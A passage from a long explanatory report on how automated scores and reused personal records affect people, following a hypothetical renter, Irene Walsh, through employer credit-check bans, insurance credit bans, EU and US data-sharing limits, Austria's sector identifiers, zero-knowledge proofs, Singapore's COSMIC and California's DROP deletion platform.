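Article 22 does not require AI or even a score, so it applies to the platform's fixed rule about fraud marks. The platform would need an exception and, if it relied on its contract with her, would have to give her a human review. It would also have to tell her that a mark from another company was the reason for its decision, which would lead her to the scorer and then to the shop.

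The Court has not decided whether a score two steps away from the refusal, like Walsh's credit score, counts as an automated decision. SCHUFA's clients used its score to decide on a contract with the person, but Walsh's credit score reaches the landlord only through the screening company's score. Her credit score still settled the outcome.

Scores that only set an order of priority often fall outside both laws. An analyst may review a purchase because of its fraud score, a welfare office may use scores to choose which claims to check first, and a recruiter may read applications from the top of a ranking. None of these steps formally refuses anyone. The court in The Hague that stopped SyRI held that a risk report could affect someone significantly without any legal consequence, but left open whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applied. In the United States, the Eightfold case may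 settle whether a ranking can count as a factor in deciding who qualifies for a job.

New American rules share some of Europe's difficulty with human sign-off. According to Epstein Becker Green, Californian regulations will require businesses, from January 2027, to offer people an opt-out or a documented reason for an exception when automated tools replace human judgment in hiring and other employment decisions. An employer whose staff approve each of the software's choices can argue that the tool hasn't replaced human judgment.

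Neither law treats Walsh's three refusals as one event. In the United States each landlord owes her a notice, and in the EU each screening company may owe her an explanation, but only of its own score. SCHUFA would go further if all three landlords had drawn strongly on a single company's score, because that company would then be answerable for a decision that shut her out of three homes. But her landlords bought from three different companies.

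## Which legal limits on reusing data have worked?

Irene Walsh can dispute the collector's entry only after three landlords have acted on it. Some laws apply earlier and forbid certain companies or agencies to use certain records at all. These laws are stricter than US credit-report law, whose list of permitted purposes lets lenders, landlords, insurers and employers read the same file.

Three questions help show whether a legal limit on reusing data has worked. Did the data stop reaching the decision? Did the people it used to count against fare better afterwards? Did the decision-makers avoid switching to something that does as much harm, to the same people or to others? A limit can succeed on one question and fail on another. The SafeRent settlement, for example, keeps an unvalidated tenant score away from landlords when voucher holders apply, but a landlord can use an ordinary credit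 score instead.

Few limits on reuse have evidence on all three tests. The best evidence comes from US state laws that stop employers from using credit reports. States passed these laws in different years, so economists could compare similar people in states with and without a ban.

### Credit reports in hiring

In a 2010 survey, about 60% of employers said they checked the credit of some or all applicants. Washington State had passed the first ban on employers' use of credit in 2007. Fuchs counts New York's ban, which took effect in April 2026, as the eleventh (*New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit*), though older studies also count Delaware. Every ban exempts some jobs, most often in finance and management.

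Employer credit checks became less common in states that banned them, but they did not stop. Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, counted the employer checks recorded by the credit bureau Equifax between 2009 and 2014. Checks fell by 7% to 11% in states with bans, relative to other states. The data are noisy and come from one bureau, and many of the remaining checks may have been for exempt jobs, so forbidden checks could have fallen much further. But the bans are hard to police because outsiders cannot see why an employer rejected an applicant.

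*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) studied the people the bans were meant to help. It used a US survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded employment week by week. The survey also asked whether a household had recently failed to pay for all its essentials, and more than a quarter of unemployed people said yes. The survey contained no credit reports, but in another survey, 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported a subprime credit score, compared with 19% of everyone else.

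Before the bans, 21.5% of these financially distressed job seekers found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job seekers. After a ban, the distressed group found jobs at a rate about 28% higher than that of similar people in other states, which closed most of the gap. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that this shortened an average 26-week search by seven weeks and was worth $3,700 in wages. Their estimate is slightly high, because a search that goes 28% faster takes about 20 weeks, saving six weeks and about $3,000.

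The gain appeared only among people whose last job was of a kind the ban covered. If it had come from stronger economies in the states with bans, people from exempt jobs should have gained too. Distressed people hired after a ban also kept their jobs longer, so employers do not seem to have hired worse workers. However, a survey would miss rare and costly problems such as embezzlement.

Ballance and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They used credit files to find small neighbourhoods where the average score was below 620. After a ban, employment among residents of these neighbourhoods rose by 3.7% to 7.5% relative to similar neighbourhoods elsewhere. They also looked at commuting across state borders. Connecticut has a ban and neighbouring Massachusetts does not, so if the ban matters, more people from poor-credit neighbourhoods in Massachusetts should find work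 in Connecticut. In border areas of this kind, such commuting rose by 4.5% to 7.6%.

As a check, the researchers assigned imaginary bans to states that had none. Between 6% and 8% of these produced a larger effect than the real bans, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

### Who lost when the reports went

Ballance and colleagues also found that employment fell, in relative terms, in neighbourhoods with average credit scores between 630 and 650. In an earlier version of the same paper, Clifford and Shoag (2016) analysed 74 million online job adverts. In cities with low credit scores, the share of adverts that asked for a college degree rose by about five percentage points after a ban, and the average experience required rose by three months. This suggests that employers who could no longer see credit reports relied more on other signals, which hurt applicants with middling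 credit but no degree.

Black applicants also did worse. Ballance and colleagues found that a ban raised unemployment among Black people of prime working age by about one percentage point relative to white people. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that bans cut the rate at which Black job seekers found work by three points and made Black people hired after a ban four points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. The two teams used different national surveys, which strengthens the result. Ballance and colleagues found a smaller loss for people under 22, but it could reflect trends that had already begun in those states.

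Black applicants lose out when employers stop seeing credit reports, even though those reports count against them on average. Ballance and colleagues explain this with a model of an employer who has little information about applicants. Suppose she hires anyone whose expected performance is at least 50, and believes that applicants from one group average 55 and those from another average 45. If a credit report is about as informative as the group average, her best estimate of an applicant's performance is halfway between the group average and the level the report suggests.

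| Applicant | Group average | Credit report suggests | Estimate with the report | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-average group, good credit | 55 | 60 | 57.5, hired | 55, hired |
| Higher-average group, poor credit | 55 | 40 | 47.5, refused | 55, hired |
| Lower-average group, good credit | 45 | 60 | 52.5, hired | 45, refused |
| Lower-average group, poor credit | 45 | 40 | 42.5, refused | 45, refused |

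The ban on employer credit checks helps applicants with poor credit from the favoured group get jobs at the expense of applicants with good credit from the other group. An applicant from the other group can no longer use her credit record to show that the employer's assumption is wrong about her. US law forbids employers to judge applicants by race, but an employer who relies on general impressions may do so without noticing.

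Bartik and Nelson argue that the reliability of the remaining evidence is a more important cause than group averages. They estimate that the errors in other screening tools, such as interviews, are about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. If the right weight for a white applicant's interview is 0.5, errors 60% larger reduce the right weight for a Black applicant's interview to 0.28, so an excellent interview helps her about half as much. A credit report therefore matters more to an applicant whose other evidence the employer discounts.

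This complicates a warning from Albanesi and Vamossy, who found that credit scores predict default less well for young, low-income and minority borrowers and cautioned against using them outside lending. But a record can be worse for one group than for another and still be better than what employers would use instead.

Employers may also have offered fewer jobs. Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, found that online job adverts fell by 5.5% in occupations covered by a ban, relative to exempt occupations in the same county. Because the figure is relative, it could also come from a rise in adverts for exempt jobs. Friedberg and colleagues found some sign of such a rise, since people without money trouble who came from exempt jobs found work faster after a ban.

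The studies looked at different people, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The same ban can help someone with an unpaid bill and hurt a Black applicant with a clean record. The teams broadly agree that total employment barely changed. Friedberg and colleagues' estimate implies that the share of distressed people in work rose by about two percentage points. Distressed people make up 18% of the labour force, so the overall share in work would rise by less than 0.4 points even if nobody else lost a job.

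Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the surveys. Bartik and Nelson's earlier work relied on a survey that visits the same addresses once a month, so it misses short spells of unemployment and people who move. When Friedberg and colleagues left such people out of their data, about three quarters of the gap between the two overall estimates disappeared. Too few Black applicants in their data lived in states with bans to tell how the bans affected them. All the evidence on distressed job seekers comes from a period of high unemployment.

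The employer bans therefore pass the treatment test for the people they were written for, but probably fail the substitute test for Black applicants. A legislature could try to reduce the loss for Black applicants, while keeping the gain for the intended group, by also limiting degree requirements that a job doesn't need. The studies did not test that combination.

A ban's effect also depends on what it hides and for how long. "Ban the box" laws only stop employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form. According to Friedberg and colleagues, studies found no rise in employment among people with a record, probably because employers ask later. Dobbie and colleagues found that removing an old bankruptcy flag did nothing for employment, but few employers care about that flag. In a survey that Friedberg and colleagues cite, 31% to 61% of employers, depending on the type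 of job, named debts in collection as the most important item in a credit report, while 3% to 17% named bankruptcy.

Walsh's $480 entry is a debt in collection. In a state with a ban, it would no longer hurt her chances with most employers, but her landlords and insurer could still see it.

### Credit scores in car insurance

California, Massachusetts and Hawaii don't let car insurers set prices by credit score. These bans are much easier to enforce than the employer bans because insurers file their pricing plans with the state, where regulators can see which factors they use. These bans are the strongest example for the flow test among the limits on credit data.

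The treatment test is harder to apply. A careful driver in California pays no surcharge for poor credit, whereas insurers in Washington charged good drivers with low credit scores nearly 80% more, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021). But the Californian may not pay less in total than she would without the ban, because premiums also depend on traffic, repair costs and the state's other rules. Insurers may also raise prices through other factors. In 2019 California's insurance department found that drivers in poorer areas and in areas with mostly minority residents got group discounts, often based on occupation or education, less often than other drivers.

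Banning the use of credit scores in car insurance also raises prices for drivers with good credit, because the scores predict claims. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission study found that this holds even among people of the same race or income. The Chronicle, a local newspaper, reported complaints about the higher prices when Washington tried its own ban.

Washington State's attempt to stop insurers from using credit scores could have provided the missing evidence. In 2021, insurance commissioner Mike Kreidler asked the legislature for a permanent ban. After the bill failed, he issued an emergency rule in March that suspended credit scoring for car, home and renter insurance, arguing that pandemic protections for borrowers had made credit scores unreliable. Trade associations said that many insurers could not change their pricing in time. By the May deadline, more than 50 had filed new plans,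 and at least 1.3 million policyholders could expect their rates to change (Insurance Journal, 2021). The ten largest car insurers, with 60% of the market, all complied, and the commissioner expected about as many premiums to rise as to fall (PropertyCasualty360, 2021).

A judge ruled against the emergency version of the rule in 2021, and the court put its replacement on hold in March 2022. In August 2022 Judge Indu Thomas held that Kreidler had exceeded his authority, because a state law specifically allowed insurers to use credit scores, though she also said that the rule did protect people from discrimination. By then, some but not all insurers had gone back to credit scoring, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022). The episode shows that insurers can drop credit scores within weeks, and that a regulator needs the legislature's backing to force them to.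 The rule did not last long enough, or apply evenly enough, to show how it affected drivers.

### European limits without measured results

The EU's revised consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers. A lender must use relevant information about a borrower's finances, such as income, debts and spending, to assess whether she can repay. The lender may not use data from social networks or the *special categories* of data that EU privacy law protects most strongly, such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

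A bank statement can reveal a person's health or religion by listing payments to a cancer clinic, a therapist or a church. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they reveal such facts indirectly. A lender that lets an AI model read a borrower's whole payment history would therefore have to keep some of it out of the assessment. The credit card company mentioned earlier used this kind of information when it marked customers as riskier for paying for marriage counselling.

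The directive is only weeks old, so nobody can yet say whether it works. It will also be harder to evaluate than the American bans because it applies from the same day throughout the EU. No member state is without the rule to serve as a comparison, although countries that passed their national laws late may provide some contrast. The directive also binds only lenders, so a landlord who looks through Walsh's social media posts doesn't break it.

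The Digital Markets Act limits how a single company can combine personal data. Since March 2024, companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, have needed a user's consent to combine personal data from one main service with data from their other services or from other companies. They also need consent to use data from one main service in another service that they provide separately. If a user refuses, the company must offer a less personalised but equivalent service. As written, the law would stop Meta from using Facebook's internal rating of a user's trustworthiness in a separate service without the user's consent.

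Meta first responded by offering Europeans a choice between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying a monthly fee for a version without adverts. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because people who refused had no equivalent free alternative. Meta had already introduced a version with less personalised adverts in November 2024, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

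Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had taken a similar approach in 2019, when it forbade Facebook to combine data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without users' free consent. It closed the case only in October 2024, after Meta had let users decide which of its accounts to link. The two cases show that authorities can force a very large company to offer a choice, though it took them years. It is much less clear how many people use that choice, or whether anyone has been treated better because of it. The law also applies only to the designated platforms, and the General Motors order binds only General Motors, so most companies that sell scores are not covered by either.

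In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg on police data analysis were unconstitutional. Police in Hesse had used software from the American company Palantir since 2017 to search and connect records from several police databases. Hamburg's law allowed similar analysis, but police there had not yet used it. The Court reasoned that linking old records with software can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis is a further intrusion on her privacy, beyond the original collection. The results could also include people who had only witnessed or reported a crime.

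The Court allowed the practice on the condition that lawmakers match the limits to the severity of the intrusion. A law that lets police analyse almost any data by almost any method must require signs of a concrete threat to something as important as life or liberty, but the threshold can be lower if the law restricts the data and methods. The ruling also builds on a German rule that police may reuse data from a serious intrusion, such as bugging a flat, for a new purpose only if that purpose could have justified a comparable intrusion.

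Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to amend its law, did so, and kept using the software. The civil rights group GFF then challenged the amended law as well. The effect resembles that of China's catalogues of permitted penalties, which limited cross-agency punishment but also gave it a firmer legal basis. The Hague court's ruling against SyRI had a more visible effect, because that system never returned under the same law.

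### Walls between US federal databases

Several laws limit how American agencies share tax, health and benefit records. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without that person's consent, but it has many exceptions and protects only citizens and permanent residents. Congress strengthened tax secrecy in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had sought the tax records of political opponents. These limits went mostly untested until March 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to remove what he called "information silos" to fight waste and fraud.

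In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people with deportation orders. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it the addresses of about 47,000. Tax law lets the IRS share limited information for a criminal investigation if the requesting agency supplies the person's name and address, but ICE made its request to get the addresses. In November a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing, and in February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times.

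In the same month, an appeals court in a different case declined to block the agreement between the two agencies, while a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The legal limit on sharing had held for decades, but when the agencies decided to share data anyway, tens of thousands of addresses had moved between them before a court stepped in.

Other courts limited data sharing without stopping it entirely. In August 2025, in a case brought by 20 states, a judge in California blocked the transfer of those states' data from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to immigration authorities. In December he allowed the authorities to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical records. Another judge restricted access to Social Security Administration data by the Department of Government Efficiency,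 the president's cost-cutting team, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June 2025 while the case continued.

These rulings concern whether records may be shared, but the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 also covers what happens afterward. Federal agencies need a written agreement to compare databases when checking benefit claims or recovering payments. An agency that finds a mismatch must normally verify it independently, tell the person and give her time to respond before cutting her benefit. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which comparisons the law covers. The law's protection is also easy to lose when a database is put to a new use.

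SAVE, a federal system that checks whether immigrants qualify for public benefits, is an example. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let states use it to check their voter rolls in bulk. Texas reported in October that SAVE had flagged 2,724 registered voters as possible noncitizens. Counties wrote to some of them asking for proof of citizenship within 30 days, and officials then found that some people on the list had already provided it when they registered. The benefits rule would have required an official to look for that proof first. If screening companies had the same duty, one of them would have had to confirm Walsh's $480 debt before her first landlord refused her.

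## Can records be kept apart by technical design?

Neither the law nor the design of its computer systems stopped the Internal Revenue Service from passing addresses to immigration officers. Some other systems are built to make records hard to join. The same three tests used for legal limits apply to these systems: whether the data stop flowing, whether people fare better, and whether something as harmful replaces the data. Most of the evidence concerns only the first test.

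### A different number in each office

Many countries give each person one number that every office uses, so two offices can join their files by sorting both on that number. Since 2004 Austria has given each sector of government its own identifier for the same person. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, explain how a central office, the source number authority, calculates it:

1. The authority takes the person's number in the register of residents and encrypts it with a secret key. The result is her source number.
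2. It joins the source number to the code for a sector, such as SA for taxes or GH for health.
3. It runs the joined text through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. That string is her identifier in that sector.

A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, gives a completely different output if the input changes at all, and is impractical to run backwards. If Irene Walsh lived in Vienna, the tax office might identify her as 7Kq2 and the health service as xB91 (real identifiers are longer). The two offices could compare their files and find no identifier in common.

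The encryption in the first step matters because numbers in the register of residents have only 12 digits. If the authority hashed them directly, a tax official could hash all trillion possible numbers with the health code, which takes a modern graphics card minutes, and look up anyone's health identifier. Without the secret key, the official doesn't know which source numbers to try. Anyone who had Walsh's source number could calculate all her identifiers, because Austrian law requires the authority to publish everything about the method except its keys, according to JUSLINE's *§ 9 E-GovG Bereichsspezifisches Personenkennzeichen (bPK)*. Offices are therefore not allowed to store source numbers, as Digital Austria's *E-Government modules & services* explains.

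When an office has good reason to send a file to another sector, it can ask the authority for the person's identifier in that sector, but gets it only in encrypted form, which it cannot match against anything. Private companies have been able to use the system since 2018. For them, the company's own number replaces the sector code (JUSLINE's *§ 14 E-GovG Erzeugung von bPK für die Verwendung des E-ID*), so a bank and an insurer get different identifiers for the same customer.

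The system handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year, so it works on a national scale. It passes the first test for automatic joins by number, but the central authority is a weak point. The authority can translate identifiers between sectors, and it learns who logs in to which service, when and how often. Krenn and colleagues warn that an intruder who read these records could build detailed profiles of millions of people. The privacy group epicenter.works objected to calculating the identifiers in one central place. Krenn and colleagues propose letting each person's device calculate them, along with a proof that the identifiers are genuine. In their tests this took less than five milliseconds. The authority would still link sectors when the law required it, but would no longer see every login.

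The second weakness is that offices also hold names. Austria's government portal receives a person's name and date of birth along with her identifier when she logs in, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Login*. If names and birth dates are as common as in the earlier matching example, the expected number of strangers among nine million residents who share her first name, surname and birth date is 0.07. Two offices could therefore usually find the right person by comparing names and birth dates, even if her name is common, and only the law stops them from doing so.

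Sector identifiers would also have done little about the Dutch fraud register, because its entries were emailed with people's names attached. No study seems to have compared how officials treat people in Austria and in countries with a single identification number, so nobody can say whether the design passes the second and third tests.

### Proving one fact

A landlord can find out whether Walsh earns at least $4,500 a month without learning her name or exact salary. With a digital credential, the tax office signs a statement of her income, which she stores on her phone. But if she shows the statement itself, the landlord learns everything in it. He also sees the tax office's signature, a unique string that two landlords could use, like an identity number, to match their records on her.

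A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids both problems. It shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Walsh's phone proves that she holds a statement signed by the tax office and that the income in it is at least $4,500. The phone makes a fresh proof each time, so two landlords can't tell from the proofs alone that they have met the same person. A simpler method is for the tax office to give her 50 signed copies, each with a different signature, and for her to use each one once. The landlords see different signatures, but the tax office can still recognise each signature it made, so a landlord who sent one back could learn whose it was.

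The European Union is about to introduce digital identity wallets, which are apps for storing and showing such credentials. Each member state must offer at least one by 24 December 2026, and regulated companies must accept them a year later, according to the identity company Namirial. Using one is voluntary, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* reported that the Netherlands had signalled it would probably miss the deadline and that Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet. In early 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no state had deployed or certified a wallet and that the specification was unfinished (Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*).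 It is therefore too early to judge how well the wallets prevent linking, which will depend on the final specification and on what each state builds.

Even a perfect proof can't hide what the landlord learns some other way. He needs Walsh's name for the lease, and a shop needs her address to deliver a desk. The shop's fraud scorer also receives her card and device details. A proof can also pass on a bad judgment. If the landlord asks whether her credit score is at least 620, her phone can't prove it, because her score is 610. He never learns that a $480 debt lowered her score, which he might have been willing to overlook.

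Wallets also make it easier to ask people for proof. Today a landlord who wants six documents has to read them, but with a wallet he could request six proofs in one tap and refuse anyone who declined. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development lists planned uses that include age checks, banking, driving licences and disability cards. Each addition is useful to someone but also gives landlords something else they could ask for.

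### What a model can still work out

Separate identifiers and minimal proofs do not stop anyone from predicting what is in a record they cannot see. Suppose a car insurer may not see credit files, and 20% of its applicants have poor credit. Three things it does know (a postcode, a preference for paying monthly and a cheap phone) are each twice as common among applicants with poor credit as among the others. If the three are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds of poor credit by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, so an applicant with all three has a 67% chance of having poor credit. The insurer could charge such applicants more without joining any records.

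Walsh would gain from this, since a false debt doesn't change her postcode or phone. The one-third of flagged applicants who have good credit but resemble people with poor credit would lose out, much as applicants with clean records did under the bans on employer credit checks. A design that separates records therefore also needs a rule about prediction, or it fails the third test.

Language models weaken the designs in a second way, because they can link accounts through what people write. Giving a person a different identifier on each site does not prevent this if she describes her job, town and dog on two of them.

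### Sharing a warning under conditions

Banks have a stronger case than most companies for sharing information. A criminal can move €40,000 through three banks in an afternoon, and each bank sees only an ordinary payment in and another out. Singapore and the Netherlands both tried to let banks see the whole chain of payments, with very different designs.

Singapore's central bank, MAS, launched the COSMIC platform on 1 April 2024 with six large commercial banks. It covered three risks: criminals hiding behind companies, the abuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction (Fintech News Singapore). A bank can ask another bank about a customer, share information without being asked, or put the customer on a watchlist that all members see, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

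The safeguards address most of what went wrong for Walsh. A bank may share information only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds, and banks may use COSMIC only against financial crime, a minister told parliament (The Edge Singapore). Under the 2021 proposal, a bank had to explain why it was concerned, not just flag the customer. The receiving bank had to give the customer a chance to explain, make its own assessment and record its decision (Global Compliance News). Banks should not end a relationship based on COSMIC information alone, and they must correct errors, especially after a customer has cleared something up (Rahmat Lim & Partners). If the fraud scorer had worked like this, the platform would have had to ask Walsh about the desk before suspending her, and the furniture shop would have had to reconsider its report once she had answered.

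Whether the banks follow these rules in practice is harder to judge. COSMIC led to the closure of more than 1,150 accounts in its first year, according to Singapore Law Watch. That figure doesn't show how many customers explained themselves and kept their accounts, which we would need to know to test whether banks meet their duty to hear customers. Banks also have an incentive to close accounts, because keeping a money launderer can bring a penalty, while dropping an honest customer loses the bank only that customer's business. The law protects banks from lawsuits over what they share if they take reasonable care and act in good faith (Rahmat Lim & Partners).

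The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended expanding COSMIC. In August 2026 MAS said it would add banks and cover more than the three original risks within two years, while guarding against "undue de-risking", or dropping customers to avoid trouble. A member of parliament has also asked whether law firms and accountants could use the platform (Fintech News Singapore). The sharing was easy to defend because the original limits were narrow, and COSMIC's success at catching criminals is now used to argue for widening them.

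Singapore's separate scheme for suspected money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts, comes closer to de facto scoring. It can restrict a person's bank accounts, phone lines and Singpass, the national digital login. In *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), a member of parliament asked how long such restrictions last. Two months earlier, another member had asked whether they would remain after an acquittal (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Bank Account Restrictions Under the Facility Restriction Framework Will Remain*, 2025).

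The Dutch design started with all customers' payments. Five banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). They pooled a year of transactions in a pilot and planned to replace their five screening models with one they would build together (ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists). A joint model can detect chains of payments that no single bank can see. But if it wrongly flags a customer, that customer is under suspicion at all five banks.

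The banks decided to wind TMNL down in 2024 because its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (O'Donoghue (2024), *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision premature (O'Donoghue (2024), *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). So the law stopped the data pooling, but not because of a finding that customers had suffered. The stop may be temporary, since the same package of EU laws appears to leave more room for banks to share data in partnerships, according to the consultancy Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025).

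### Flags that expire

Expiry is the only technique here with evidence of how it affects people. The studies of old credit marks found that it helped people find work in Sweden but not in the United States. The drawback is that lenders lose a useful warning.

How long a record lasts matters most for people who are assessed often. A US credit file can show a debt in collection for about seven years. Someone who applies for four things a year, such as a flat, a credit card, an insurance policy and a phone contract, would face that entry 28 times, but only four times if it expired after one year. Expiry also has to cover copies, so each entry needs to carry its end date and every recipient has to obey it. Otherwise, a screening company can keep using a file it bought the month before the bureau deleted the entry.

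### One request to 650 brokers

California built the largest deletion system in January 2026. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) sends one person's request to more than 650 registered data brokers. DROP and the brokers hash phone numbers, email addresses and other details in the same way so that the results match, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains, whereas Austria adds a different code for each sector to prevent matches. A broker that finds a match must delete the person's data, and delete it again if it later collects the same data. Hashing protects a phone number only weakly, though, since a broker could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

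Brokers have had to process requests since August, and report one of these results for each person:

| Reported status | What it means | What the broker may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | It found and removed her data | Data that the law exempts |
| Exempted | It found her data, but the law lets it keep them | All of it |
| Opted out of sale | Her details matched several people | All of it, but it may not sell it |
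| Not found | It has no data on her, or could not match them | Possibly data under an old phone number or email |

Matching records to people is the weak point here too. If a family shares a phone number, brokers may opt its members out of the sale of their data instead of deleting it. People can add their phone's advertising ID and their car's identification number to their DROP request because some brokers identify people by them (CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026)).

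California's DROP lets people send one deletion request to every registered data broker. By early October, at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and 100 or more had done so for 70%. By late November, DROP had more than 600,000 users, with an average of over 200 deletions each (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). Before DROP, about a quarter of the state's registered brokers had said in their latest disclosures that they had received no deletion requests (Bloomberg Government, *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*). Sending one request to all brokers is a better design than sending 650 separate ones.

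However, Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print* that the brokers report these deletions themselves. Outsiders who want to check have to look for data that brokers say they no longer have, and in June the news site The Markup began recruiting readers to help it do so (The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026)). Companies that bought a file before the broker deleted it still have their copies. A law that takes effect in January 2027 will require businesses to delete data they obtained from third parties (CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026)), but only if the person asks each business.

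DROP also leaves out much of the data used to decide who gets a home or a loan. California's definition of a data broker excludes companies to the extent that the state's insurance privacy law, the federal financial privacy law or the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers them (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*). EPIC's *Privacy Law Exemptions Often Let Data Brokers Off the Hook* (2025) criticises such exemptions in many state laws. Brokers may also keep information from public records, which often include court files on evictions.

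If Walsh lived in California and used DROP, the credit bureau could therefore keep the $480 debt, and the three screening companies could go on using it. Her fraud mark is less certain to stay. A fraud scorer that denies being a consumer reporting agency can't easily use that exemption, but it could argue that it needs the mark for security, which California's privacy law accepts as a reason to keep data. The advertising brokers would delete their records of her shopping habits, which none of the companies that refused her had used.

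## Can anyone assess the combined effect on one person?

Because of one missing desk, Irene Walsh was refused three flats, a room and an online order between April and July, and her car insurance cost $310 a year more. She could complain about every company that turned her down, but each complaint would concern that company alone, and no regulator is responsible for assessing the combined effect.

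In the EU, the AI Act is designed to assess AI systems one at a time. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its core to the EU's product safety rules for goods such as lifts and toys. Under those rules, a maker states what a product is for, shows that it is safe for that purpose and answers to an authority that inspects goods on the market. An inspector can test a lift without knowing about the other lifts in town, because one lift's breakdown does not make another more dangerous. But the harm from a landlord's refusal depends partly on whether other landlords refuse too.

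Kaminski and Selbst argue that scoring systems work more like bureaucracies than like products. They also find that the AI Act gives individuals few ways to enforce it. If a data protection authority rejects a person's GDPR complaint, she can take the authority to court, and her case may reach the EU's Court of Justice, as the SCHUFA case did. The AI Act creates no such right to sue an authority or a provider, although national law may allow such suits.

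Even a conscientious provider may leave the combined effect out of its risk assessment. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to people's rights, but covers only those they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, describes two readings. Under the first, a provider may ignore a risk that it cannot design away. Under the second, it must not sell the system if that risk is unacceptable. One of Walsh's screening companies cannot design away refusals based on its rivals' scores, so under the first reading it can ignore them. Smuha also objects that providers decide which remaining risks are acceptable, although other people bear them.

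Companies can also each deny responsibility for a bad outcome. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that sellers of scores would blame their customers, while the customers would claim that the score had not decided the outcome. The Commission has since partly addressed this problem by applying the ban on social scoring to both. They also criticized the draft's ban on manipulative AI because harm can build up without any single event serious enough to meet a legal threshold. That criticism applies equally to scoring.

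Checking one system at a time keeps the evidence in one place, and the company under inspection knows what it must fix. The Act's defenders can also point to other laws that protect individuals, above all the GDPR. But the GDPR, too, deals with one company at a time, and as Toups and colleagues note, a company often cannot see what the others decided and has no incentive to act alone.

### Legal ideas that count sums

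Facts that are harmless on their own can be revealing when combined. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this the *aggregation problem*. For example, a pharmacy receipt and a parking ticket from outside a clinic may together suggest a diagnosis.

The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1989, when journalists asked the FBI for one man's criminal record. Anyone could have looked up many such entries in public court files, one courthouse at a time. The Court still let the FBI withhold the record, because a compiled file exposes a person more than scattered records do. That reasoning fits merged scores, where the harm comes from joining records, but it is less useful when three landlords refuse the same person without combining their records.

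US search law raises a similar question. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, and under the *mosaic theory* a court asks whether police have collected so much data that together it amounts to a search, even if no single piece does. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

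In June 2026 the Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a geofence warrant, which asks a company which phones were near a place at a given time. It held, six to three, that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location data from Google, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026), a notice for federal defenders. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the case concerned a few hours of data, not days or months. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If a few hours already count as a search, courts have less reason to add up days. In any case, the Fourth Amendment does not bind private landlords.

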